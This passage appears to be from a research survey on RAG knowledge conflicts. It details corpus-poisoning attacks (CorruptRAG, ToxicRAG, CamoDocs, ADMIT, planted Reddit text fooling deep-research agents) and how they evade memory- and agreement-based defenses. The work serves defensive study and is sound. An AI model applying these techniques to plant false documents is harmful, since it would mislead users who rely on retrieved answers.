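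Operators have better ways to find out when a model's knowledge ends than asking the model. *Dated Data* (2024) measures the probability a model assigns to news text from each month, which falls once the training data run out, but this requires access to the model's probabilities. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff, but not past the release date if the weights don't change afterwards. The model's memory is therefore not evidence against a report of an event that happened after its release.

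### Changing only the date of the question

A model may not use the right dates even when they are in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 of their knowledge reversals, chosen because official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave a model two prompts with the same old document, question, answer options and instructions. One prompt had a question date on which the old recommendation was still valid, and the other had a later date on which it wasn't. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one.

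Their measure is the share of old answers chosen while the document was valid minus the share chosen after it had expired. A model that always switches scores 100, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two other versions, the prompt included the document's expiry date, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
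|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen 72B switched correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 70B in 7. When the prompt stated the end of validity, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 when the prompt used a sentence and in all 50 when it used a table. The smaller models improved much less.

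Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. Part of the failure may be missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning. For example, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024, so a document describing the doctrine supports the right answer for 2023 but the wrong one for 2025. A model can work this out from the dates only if it has information about the ruling. Llama 3.1's training data reportedly end in December 2023, so they would not include it.

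When the end of validity is stated, the model doesn't need that knowledge, because it only has to compare two dates. All the stated dates were true, so the near-perfect scores don't show that a model can tell a real end date from an invented one.

In a separate test on the 87 medical reversals, the two smaller models labelled documents as current, superseded or uncertain, given the dates of the document and the question. Qwen 7B labelled 86 of the 87 up-to-date documents current, but only 10 of the outdated ones. Llama 8B labelled every outdated document superseded, along with 39 of the up-to-date ones. Qwen's labels could help filter out old advice, but the outdated documents also carried older dates, so the model may have relied on the dates, and a planted document can carry a new one.

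The models still followed documents that they labelled uncertain. Qwen labelled the outdated document uncertain for 49 of the questions it had answered correctly by itself. When a separate prompt told it to follow that document, it got 36 of those 49 wrong. A system would therefore have to act on the label, for example by removing the document before the model answers.

When told to follow an up-to-date document, six models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, but they often followed the old advice too.

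### Copying the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models to see how the date affects the answer. As a model reads, it computes a list of numbers, called its internal state, at each position in the text. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the question date and copied the internal state at that date from the prompt in which the document was valid into the one in which it had expired. This technique is called activation patching.

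The copied state made the model favour the old answer again. In Qwen, it changed the difference between the two answers' scores by 23.08, almost the same as the 23.07 from changing the date itself. In Llama, the figures were 7.82 and 7.78. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect, and copying the state around the document's own date had almost no effect.

The close match is less surprising than it looks because they copied the state at the first layer, where it presumably contains little besides the date itself. Copying it there is nearly the same as typing in the other date.

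The later layers are more informative. The effect reached the position where the model chooses its answer mainly in the middle and later layers, and attention heads, which carry information between positions, accounted for much of the early effect there. Ahmed and colleagues identified influential heads on ten questions and tested them on ten others, where 8 of 10 heads in Qwen and 7 of 15 in Llama still had a significant effect. The same heads also contributed when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold.

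The models seem to treat a stated expiry date as an ordinary comparison, and would probably process a false date the same way. The evidence comes from only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model had already switched its answer correctly.

### Words that signal a change

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* that dates had little effect, this time with ordinary search results. They had models classify why the results for a query disagreed, with "outdated information" and "misinformation" as separate categories. Eleven of the models were classifiers that return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Removing the publication dates, or adding a ranking by recency, did not significantly change their accuracy in any of 22 tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 69% of the outdated cases with the dates and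 67% without them.

Khatri and colleagues think the models rely on wording such as "former" and "as of", and on the conflicting values themselves. They didn't test this by changing the wording. If they are right, an attacker can easily fake the cue by writing, for example, "former chief executive Sam Altman".

The benchmark contains only five natural cases of misinformation, so the researchers made more by rewriting one search result for each of 96 queries to support a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 52% of the altered cases as misinformation, along with 3% of the unaltered versions. It classified another 20% of the altered cases as a different kind of conflict and the remaining 28% as having no conflict. The false results contained a substituted name or value but weren't designed to pose as updates. Results that were would presumably be harder to recognise.

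A correct classification helps. When the prompt included the true type of conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 87% of outdated cases as intended, up from 73%. When a model predicted the type instead, whether results improved across all the queries depended on which language model judged the answers.

### Ranking newer documents higher

If models make poor use of dates, the retrieval system can use them instead. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, which reorders the retrieved documents before the model sees them. It gives document D this score for question Q:

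score(D, Q) = 0.5 · similarity(D, Q) + 0.5 · recency(D) + 0.1 · supersession(D)

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about one recommendation replacing another. Each question had one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong because of the outdated documents, before and after re-ranking.

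| Subject and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64 → 54 | 67 → 66 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70 → 61 | 75 → 71 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61 → 56 | 60 → 57 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62 → 53 | 49 → 51 |

With correct dates, the improvement was 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four differences were statistically significant, but the rates stayed above 50%. Without dates, there was almost no benefit. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the up-to-date document and did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

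That failure follows from the formula. Suppose the Wikipedia passage on Altman is the oldest document in the index, the planted passage about Cook is the newest, and both have a similarity of 0.8 to the question. The Wikipedia passage scores 0.4 and the planted one scores 0.9, or 1.0 if it mentions that Cook replaced Altman. Even with perfect similarity, the Wikipedia passage would score only 0.5. A genuine report of a successor would get the same advantage, so the re-ranker defends against old documents but can rank a false new one higher.

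### Who vouches for the date?

Whoever writes a document can also make up its date, its description of what changed and the period its claim covers. Su and colleagues built one class of false claims by swapping a name in a true statement and adding start and end dates. If an attacker can write to the corpus, such details are useful evidence only if something outside the document supports them.

The operator of a corpus can record when each page first arrived, and the page's author can't alter that record. It would expose a passage dated 2022 that arrived yesterday, which would prevent an attacker from inventing a history for a claim. The record wouldn't help against a false report with an accurate date.

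To tell a genuine update from a false one, the system needs a source that would know about the change. Ahmed and colleagues took their validity dates from official sources. A company could do the same for its internal rules by recording which version replaced which, as long as the people who can add pages can't edit that record. To check a claim about OpenAI's leadership, a system could look for an announcement on OpenAI's website or for independent news reports, but both may be missing in the first hours after a real change.

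## How do attackers defeat checks based on memory and agreement?

In most tests so far, the attacker didn't know about the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defense and writes the planted passages to get past it. Every check relies on an assumed difference between planted and genuine text, and an attacker can try to write passages that lack that difference.

Researchers have tested some of the attacks below against defenses that use the model's memory. They have tested others only on undefended systems or against different kinds of filters. The tests without a memory-based defense show that an attack can mislead a model, but not that it would get past a memory check.

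### Calling the right answer outdated

CorruptRAG, the single-passage attack that Korn used to compare four designs, uses a passage that describes the right answer as outdated, so the contradiction looks like an update. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports the original tests, which used four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. CorruptRAG produced the attacker's answer on 84 to 98% of questions, depending on the question set and the model, while a single black-box PoisonedRAG passage did so on 52 to 83%.

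A single passage can succeed this often partly because few of the passages retrieved with it support the right answer. For 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4o mini judged how many of the five passages retrieved from a clean corpus supported the right answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed about the same when the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30.

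Strengthening the correct evidence worked much better against PoisonedRAG than against CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions, one such defense lowered PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. This is probably because a CorruptRAG passage gives the model a reason to discount every source that contradicts the passage, however many there are.

CorruptRAG passages are also hard to recognise as attacks. A language model that screened text for attacks caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless text. Filtering for words such as "outdated" would probably not help much, because the attack still worked when any one of its four main keywords was missing.

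Unlike those defenses, TrustRAG uses the model's memory. Jung and colleagues ran CorruptRAG against it, and the attack succeeded on 15 to 36% of questions across three open models and three question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 30% of questions with TrustRAG and 81% when the system only reranked its passages. TrustRAG's cluster filter can't detect a lone planted passage, so its second stage, which includes the comparison with memory, presumably provided most of the protection.

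The results also depended heavily on the model. CorruptRAG succeeded against TrustRAG on 19% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini but only 3.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests don't show how much of the attack's success came from claiming that the right answer is outdated. To measure that, Jung and colleagues would also have needed to test TrustRAG against a single false passage without that claim. Their PoisonedRAG tests used ten passages per question, which the cluster filter catches easily.

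*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a false account of how the answer changed to the planted passage. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted passage correctly says that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, then falsely claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected a mistake and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

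They planted one such document per question and tested four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). The attack succeeded on 86 to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80% from HotpotQA and 61 to 63% from MS-MARCO. On MS-MARCO, the retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, so the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the questions where its document was retrieved. By the same calculation, a reworded version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 70 to 75% and PoisonedRAG on 39 to 49%.

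The set-up probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The Natural Questions corpus held only about 120 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the retrieved documents were planted, many of them for other questions. A full corpus would contain far more genuine text about each subject.

The comparison between ToxicRAG and other attacks is also shaky. Two runs that appear to have used the same settings, with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, gave attack success rates of 88% and 71%. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the next best attack, which was never more than 11 points.

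Lu and colleagues left defenses to future work, so their study doesn't show whether ToxicRAG would defeat a memory check. TRIS looks vulnerable to the attack, because it keeps a contradictory passage when there is evidence of an update, and the invented story supplies that evidence. But the cast of a 1995 film can't change, so a system that estimates how long facts stay true would have a reason to keep a confident answer of "Greg Wise", unless it accepted the story as a correction of an old mistake.

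### Making one claim look like many

An attacker can fake agreement by planting several passages, but whether this helps depends on the defense. Jung and colleagues measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded against TrustRAG and the voting method of Pan and colleagues, using GPT-5.4-mini on HotpotQA.

| Attack | Planted passages per question | Voting | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 15 | 19 |
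| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 60 | 6 |

Under voting, a single planted passage can affect only one group, but ten passages can win most of the groups. TrustRAG's cluster filter is weaker against a single passage, because it recognises planted passages by their similarity to one another. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG passages per question instead of one, the attack success rate against TrustRAG fell from 30% to 8% with Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who doesn't know which defense a system uses therefore has to guess whether to plant one passage or many.

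ToxicRAG fakes agreement within a single document by naming up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the false answer. A system that counts documents would count this as one source, but the model reading the document may treat the named institutions as separate confirmations, much as the models tested by Metales and colleagues did with copied reports.

However, the evidence that the institutions matter is weak. Lu and colleagues varied the number of names they requested from 5 to 25 and saw little change in the attack success rate. No comparison removes only the institutions, so the effect could come entirely from the story.

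ReliabilityRAG makes agreement harder to fake while honest documents are in the majority. The model answers from each passage alone, and the defense keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. A planted passage vague enough to stay in that group with the honest ones gives little support to the attacker's answer. Shen and colleagues found this trade-off in their own adaptive test, where text that passed the contradiction check misled the model less. The trade-off disappears if the attacker plants enough passages to form the largest group.

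### Planted passages that don't look alike

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG passages usually contain the user's question, which helps the retriever find them but also makes them easy to catch. In tests by Jung and colleagues, a filter that removed near-copies of the question kept the success rates of both attacks, and of planted instructions, below 12% with every model and question set.

Jung and colleagues designed their own attack, CamoDocs, to avoid both this giveaway and the similarity that TrustRAG detects. Its passages leave out the question and mix each false claim with harmless text on the same subject. The attack also alters words in the harmless text so that the passages' embeddings lie further apart. The question filter barely affected CamoDocs, and it succeeded on 72 to 78% of HotpotQA questions across five models.

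Altering words helped the attack most against TrustRAG. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, mixing in harmless text gave an attack success rate of 11.5%. Altering words to spread out the embeddings raised it to 28.7%, while replacing words at random gave 16.3%.

Jung and colleagues also tested two newer commercial models with seven defenses, using only questions from HotpotQA. The table gives the average ASR across all seven defenses, followed by the ASR with TrustRAG alone, in percent.

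| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini, average | GPT-5.4-mini, TrustRAG | Claude Haiku 4.5, average | Claude Haiku 4.5, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 33.2 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| PoisonedRAG | 44.8 | 5.6 | 42.6 | 3.7 |
| CorruptRAG | 40.9 | 19.4 | 32.3 | 3.5 |
| CamoDocs | 61.8 | 23.9 | 55.1 | 8.3 |

CamoDocs has the highest average success rates, 61.8% and 55.1%, but TrustRAG, the only one of the seven defenses that compares documents with the model's memory, cut the attack's success rates to 23.9% and 8.3%. These figures don't separate the effect of the memory comparison from that of TrustRAG's cluster filter. Jung and colleagues object that TrustRAG achieves such low rates partly by discarding useful documents, as it did on NeoQA.

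Against TrustRAG, CorruptRAG was more successful than CamoDocs on the open models, even though it planted one passage instead of ten. Its ASR was higher in all nine combinations of model and question set, although often by only a point or two. CamoDocs did better than CorruptRAG against TrustRAG only on the two commercial models. CamoDocs is therefore mainly an improvement against filters that look at the form of a passage.

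The high averages also apply only to HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 8B, CamoDocs averaged 61% on HotpotQA, but 32% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG did better on the latter two, at 42% and 43%. Jung and colleagues didn't report the commercial models' results on those two datasets.

The attack still seriously reduced accuracy where it worked. With TrustRAG defending against CamoDocs, Llama answered 33.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, less than the 37.2% it achieved with no documents.

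The changes CamoDocs makes to disguise its text leave it making little sense in places, even after a step that favours more natural wording. A person would notice this, and a perplexity filter might too.

TRIS provides a more direct test of whether a memory check helps once an attacker has evaded a filter. Its second layer removes passages that open with a near-copy of the question, so Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the question in the planted passages. With the third layer, the memory check, turned off, the attack succeeded on 32% of 100 questions from Natural Questions. Turning it on cut the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points.

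That result shows that the memory check can catch passages that the structural filter misses, but the rewording targeted the second layer, not the memory check. Bin Munir and colleagues describe two stronger attackers but haven't tested them. The first knows which encoder the clustering layer uses and writes passages that land in the majority cluster. The second also knows the filter's thresholds and the model's closed-book answer, and writes a false claim that is as plausible to the model as that answer. They call the lack of such tests the most important limitation of their evaluation.

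An attacker may not need inside access to learn the model's closed-book answer. For a well-known fact, it is usually the correct answer, which CorruptRAG's attacker already has to know. Writing a falsehood as plausible to the model as that answer is harder, but Luo and colleagues found that models usually fail to flag the most plausible false documents.

### Claims the model has no opinion about

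If a page recommends a restaurant that doesn't exist, the model has probably never encountered the name, so a memory check has nothing to compare it with.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested claims of this kind in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches, collecting pages and writing a report with citations. The attacker adds a short text to a page that anyone can edit or comment on, such as a Reddit thread, and does not need to know the user's exact question or the agent's searches.

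In one test, researchers added 12 words recommending an invented Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search-result excerpt of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. The agent's report listed Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", alongside real restaurants, and cited the thread.

Checking for agreement also offers little protection against planted recommendations. "Sol Azteca is good" doesn't contradict "Matt's El Rancho is good", so a method that looks for contradictions, such as ReliabilityRAG, finds none. A vote would help only if the system required several sources for each recommendation, but then it would also drop good restaurants that only one page mentions.

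Running many searches does not guarantee many independent sources. When Zhang and colleagues ran three open agents on 176 questions in 11 topic groups, the same pages kept turning up. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. User-written pages made up 17 to 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved, so an attacker can find a page that many related searches return.

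Adding as few as 13 words to the excerpt of one such page was often enough. The agents received the altered excerpt in 57 to 76% of runs, and in those runs the report named the attacker's choice 38 to 51% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 22 to 39% of all runs. The study's abstract gives the 38 to 51% figure without mentioning that it covers only runs where the agents received the altered excerpt, which makes the attack look more reliable. When the agents read whole Reddit threads and the added text made up at most 4% of a thread, the rate among runs where they received the altered text was still 30 to 53%.

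An invented product can do more harm than an invented restaurant. In a test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, changing one page led the agents to recommend an invented compound in 10% of reports.

Zhang and colleagues altered search results inside their test system rather than pages on the live web, so they couldn't run the full attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents, which search on the companies' own servers. About 12% of the citations in Google's reports pointed to user-written pages, so those reports at least use the kind of source the attack relies on.

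People appear to be trying this outside the laboratory. After an early version of the study became public, several online communities told the researchers that they had received posts meant to influence AI answers. A forum on medical supplements changed its moderation rules. These reports don't establish that a chatbot repeated the claims. In a better-known case, Google's AI Overviews recommended glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Nobody had planted the joke to fool a language model, but the case shows that a system can repeat a claim from one user's comment even when common sense contradicts it.

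Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defense, none of which compared documents with the model's memory. Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Filters that looked for anomalies in the retrieved text or in the finished report didn't reliably find the planted recommendations. A memory check that keeps documents when the model is unsure, as TRIS does, would presumably let most of the planted recommendations through. A stricter check that rejected every unfamiliar name would also reject new restaurants and products, which people use search to find.

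### Planted evidence in fact-checking

Some RAG systems check claims instead of answering questions. They retrieve evidence and decide whether it supports or refutes the claim. These systems should be harder to poison, because they often search trusted sources and the prompt usually contains genuine evidence against the planted text.

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses planted passages written to override the evidence that contradicts them. One targets the true claim that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. It reads like a Reuters report that another actor performed all the scenes and the studio added DiCaprio's likeness digitally. Cast lists and reviews naming DiCaprio no longer count against the false claim, because the story explains why they would name him.

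They tested 100 claims from each of four sets covering general knowledge, health, science and climate. An attack counted as successful only if it turned "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse, so changing a verdict to "not enough information" didn't count. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across the four sets, in percent, when the system retrieved ten passages.

| Model | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
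|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21–48 | 59–82 |
| o1-mini | 40–55 | 59–66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43–58 | 73–85 |

One planted passage among ten reversed a fifth to more than half of the verdicts. With a single passage, ADMIT beat PoisonedRAG by 8 percentage points on average, but CorruptRAG did better against GPT-4o on the health and climate claims. ADMIT's advantage over PoisonedRAG grew to 14 points with five passages. Some models gave the attacker's verdict but expressed doubts about the evidence in their explanations.

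Wu and colleagues also measured how much the model's own knowledge protected it. They asked the model for a verdict without retrieval, then compared that verdict with the one it gave based on clean evidence and with the correct one.

| What the model and the evidence indicated before the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| The model's own verdict, the evidence and the truth all agreed | 52 |
| The model's own verdict conflicted with the one based on evidence | 75 |
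| Neither gave a definite verdict | 98 |

Prior knowledge helped, but the attack still reversed half of the verdicts that the model had right both from memory and with clean evidence. The models in these tests were free to follow the planted passage. A rule that kept the closed-book verdict would have protected all the claims in the first row, but it would also have rejected genuine updates. In the last row, the model had no verdict from memory to keep, and the attack almost always succeeded. Wu and colleagues point out that health and climate claims may often fall into that group because reliable information about them can be scarce.

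Defenses based on agreement had mixed results. Judging each passage separately and taking a majority vote often made the attack more successful, especially on scientific claims. One possible reason is that a planted passage always clearly supports or rejects the claim, while a genuine one may address only part of it. Grouping the passages that agree and choosing the group with the highest confidence, much as Astute RAG does, worked better, but some attacks still succeeded.

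Agents that can search repeatedly are still vulnerable to poisoning. Wu and colleagues tested such agents after planting passages for all the claims in the corpus at once. The attack success rate rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as they planted more passages per claim. The agents tended to answer confidently instead of reporting that the evidence conflicted. Korn's agentic system resisted planted passages better than plain RAG, but he planted only one per question.

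A classifier trained to recognise fake news labelled nearly all of ADMIT's passages as real. Like the other defenses, it judged only the text, whereas real fact-checkers can also look at who published a page and when. A passage that reads like a Reuters report but comes from an unrelated website would fail a simple check of its address.

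## When does weighing the two sources raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A check that makes a model rely less on its retrieved documents raises accuracy when the documents are false and lowers it when they are true. Whether the check raises accuracy overall depends on the share of right contexts, meaning how often the answer supported by the retrieved text is true. *Don't Pick a Winner* builds a theory around this share and tests it on thirteen existing methods.

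### Why a fixed rule's score is a straight line

The theory gives a system one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing when the system declines to answer. A system's score is therefore the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. If π is the share of right contexts, the average score is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is the score when the context is right and S(0) the score when it is wrong. If those two numbers stay the same everywhere, the formula describes a straight line. They do stay the same if the system always follows the same procedure and deployments differ only in how often the context is right, not in what right and wrong contexts look like. The confidence rule is fixed in this sense, because its threshold doesn't depend on π.

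The same arithmetic gives a break-even point for the checks that Huang and colleagues tested. Using GPT-4o mini's accuracy with true and false documents, the lines for the plain prompt (93% and 10%) and the confidence rule (81% and 52%) cross where

93π + 10(1 − π) = 81π + 52(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.78. The confidence rule therefore raises accuracy if fewer than 78% of the documents are right, and lowers it if more are. The implicit self-guided prompt scored 92% and 46%, so it beats the plain prompt until about 97% of the documents are right, although rounding makes that last figure rough.

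### Which source to believe in a conflict

Suppose a model's memory is right on 80% of questions, memory and documents make errors independently, and they never give the same wrong answer. The two sources then agree only when both are right. The table shows how often each kind of conflict occurs, as a percentage of all questions.

| | 90% of contexts right | 50% of contexts right |
|---|---|---|
| Document right, memory wrong | 18 | 10 |
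| Memory right, document wrong | 8 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| All conflicts | 28 | 60 |

When a retrieved document conflicts with the model's memory, the better one to trust depends on how often the deployment's documents are right, even if the model and its knowledge stay the same. When 90% of documents are right, the document is right in 18 of 28 conflicts, or 64%, and memory is right in 29%. When 50% are right, the document is right in 17% of conflicts and memory in 67%.

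If π is how often the document is right and m is how often the model's memory is right, the document is the better choice when π(1 − m) > (1 − π)m, which simplifies to π > m. A model that is right 80% of the time should therefore not overrule documents that are right 95% of the time, unless something about the question, such as the model's high confidence, favours its own answer.

Three fixed rules would score as follows in this example.

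| Share of right contexts | Always use the document | Always use memory | Answer only if they agree | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

As the share of contexts that are right (π) increases, each rule's score rises linearly or stays level. Answering from memory scores best until π reaches 75%, answering only when the sources agree scores best from there to 83%, and answering from the document scores best after that. Because the best score at each π is the highest of several straight lines, it forms a convex curve, which can bend upwards but never downwards. A fixed rule matches this curve only in the range where that rule is best, so a system needs to know π to get the best score throughout.

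### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

Bayes' rule separates two reasons for believing the document in a conflict:

odds for the document = prior odds × P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | memory right)

When 90% of contexts are right, the prior odds in the example are 18 to 8. Evidence changes these odds only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. AdaCAD computes its weight from a symmetric divergence, which measures how far a passage shifts a model's answer from "Altman" to "Cook" but not whether the passage is true.

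The divergence could still be useful despite this symmetry, because a model might be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The divergence would then tend to be larger when memory is right. The theorem in *Don't Pick a Winner* rules this out by assuming that, among conflicts, the divergence is statistically unrelated to which source is right. Under that assumption, each source's chance of being right is the same at every value of the divergence, and so is the best choice (document, memory or no answer). A rule that uses the divergence therefore can't beat one that ignores it.

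The researchers tested the assumption by measuring AdaCAD's weight at the first output token of Llama 3.1 8B. With false contexts, the weight averaged 0.345 on questions the model answered correctly without any context and 0.343 on questions it got wrong without one. With true contexts, it averaged 0.284 across all questions. A higher weight is therefore a weak sign that the context is false, but it also makes AdaCAD rely more on that context.

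These averages only partly support the assumption, because they don't compare conflicts where the document is right with conflicts where memory is right. The theorem doesn't cover CK-PLUG, whose entropy-based measure isn't symmetric.

### One question, four contexts

The researchers built a benchmark called GRACE from questions about facts in Wikidata. Each question comes with related facts as its context, in four versions:

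- **Clean:** the original facts, which lead to the right answer.
- **Broken:** the same facts with one necessary fact missing.
- **Wrong branch:** false facts in place of the ones that lead to the answer.
- **Competing:** the true and the false facts together.

In one wrong-branch example, the question is which award John Steinbeck received, and the context gives the Alabama Hall of Fame instead of the Nobel Prize in Literature. The question and the model's closed-book answer are the same in all four versions, so any change in a method's score comes from the context.

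The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B on 675 questions. GenRead answers from text the model writes itself, without using the context. The last row shows the system the researchers propose.

| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
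| TCR | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Proposed system | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

None of the existing methods did well on both clean and wrong-branch contexts. AdaCAD had the highest score on clean contexts and one of the lowest on false ones. Astute RAG's accuracy fell much less on false contexts, but it lost most of the benefit of true ones. A larger open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, showed the same pattern. The retrained version of TCR did worse than a plain prompt on false contexts, which adds to the doubts about its published figures.

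Llama could answer 267 of the questions correctly without any context. When given a false context for these questions, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD, 48% with CAD and 20% with the plain prompt. With the plain prompt, Llama mostly declined to answer, and it gave the right answer 12% of the time, compared with 13% with AdaCAD. Qwen, however, answered wrongly on 72% of the comparable questions with the same plain prompt.

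The researchers conclude that amplifying the context turns refusals into wrong answers. Their results don't fit this explanation neatly, because CAD always amplifies the context more than AdaCAD does (its weight was 1, while AdaCAD's couldn't exceed 0.69 in these tests), yet CAD made fewer errors. The prompts also differed. The plain prompt included "insufficient" as a possible reply and a statement that neither source was automatically authoritative, while CAD and AdaCAD used AdaCAD's question-answering prompt. Running AdaCAD's prompt with ordinary decoding would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

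### A system that takes the share as a setting

The proposed system lets the operator state π. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the context, then writes short notes on what it knows. A note can confirm or contradict a fact in the context, add another fact, or supply a missing link. The system repeats this step six times and counts how often each note recurs.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The system words the note to match, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
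3. The model reads the context again with these notes and reports separately what the context says and what it knows itself.
4. A trained classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts it for π. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines.

The adjustment applies to answers that come from the context:

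new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of right contexts in the selector's training data, which was 0.25. Suppose the selector gives the context's answer a probability of 0.40, or odds of 0.67. If the operator states that 75% of contexts are right, the odds rise ninefold to 6, a probability of 0.86. Strictly, the probability of a conflicting answer from memory should fall at the same time, but the system leaves it unchanged and so slightly favours memory.

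With π at 0.25, the system scored 45.3 on GRACE with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, a vote among several sampled answers. With Llama it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5 for the plain prompt. Without the notes, the system scored lower than these existing methods, at 23.6 with Qwen and 20.6 with Llama.

The researchers also mixed clean and wrong-branch contexts in different proportions and set π to the true share. With Qwen, the system beat the best existing method for each mixture by 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were right, 21 points when half were, and 1.5 points when 99% were. With Llama, the lead was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once three-quarters of the contexts were right. The theory predicts a shrinking lead, since following the context is already close to the best rule when nearly every context is right.

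These leads probably overstate what an operator would gain. The researchers trained the network and the selector on 1,000 other GRACE questions, and they reported scores on the questions they had used during development. They also knew π, which an operator would have to estimate.

The system also lost accuracy on facts that change. On 56 questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns them, Qwen scored 16 points lower with the system than with the plain prompt when the context was correct. The researchers attribute this drop to the model using outdated memory instead of the current context, and recommend a higher π for such questions.

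### Tests outside GRACE

The researchers froze the system and registered their predictions before testing it on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents had altered answers. Nearly every method scores below zero on such a mixture. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, ahead of the plain prompt (−40.2), CK-PLUG (−41.3) and TCR (−54.7). GenRead scored higher, at −9.5, by ignoring the documents and declining to answer 62% of the questions. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, about the same as Astute RAG (−22.2) and above the plain prompt (−53.9).

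With Llama, the plain prompt overtook the system once about 40% of the documents were unaltered, and at 75% it led by 42.7 to 24.0. A formatting fault that cut off some of the answers from the context contributed to this. With Qwen, which didn't have the fault, the system did at least as well as the plain prompt at every mixture tested.

The selector's probabilities were also badly calibrated on ClashEval. With Llama, it gave answers an average probability of 0.49 when only 18% of them were right. Setting π to 11%, the true share of right contexts, lowered the calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. The selector had learned from short Wikidata facts, whereas ClashEval uses prose passages. Changing π adjusts only for a different share of right contexts, so it can't correct for a different kind of document. An operator would need labelled examples of the kind of documents the system will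 handle.

On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen's closed-book answers were right 33% of the time and wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0 at its default setting of π = 0.25, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. Increasing π to 0.99 raised the score to 8.8. Weighing the two sources lowers accuracy here because the model's knowledge of the subject is too poor to correct anything. The Llama version of this test is not very informative because the plain prompt never produced an answer that began with yes or no.

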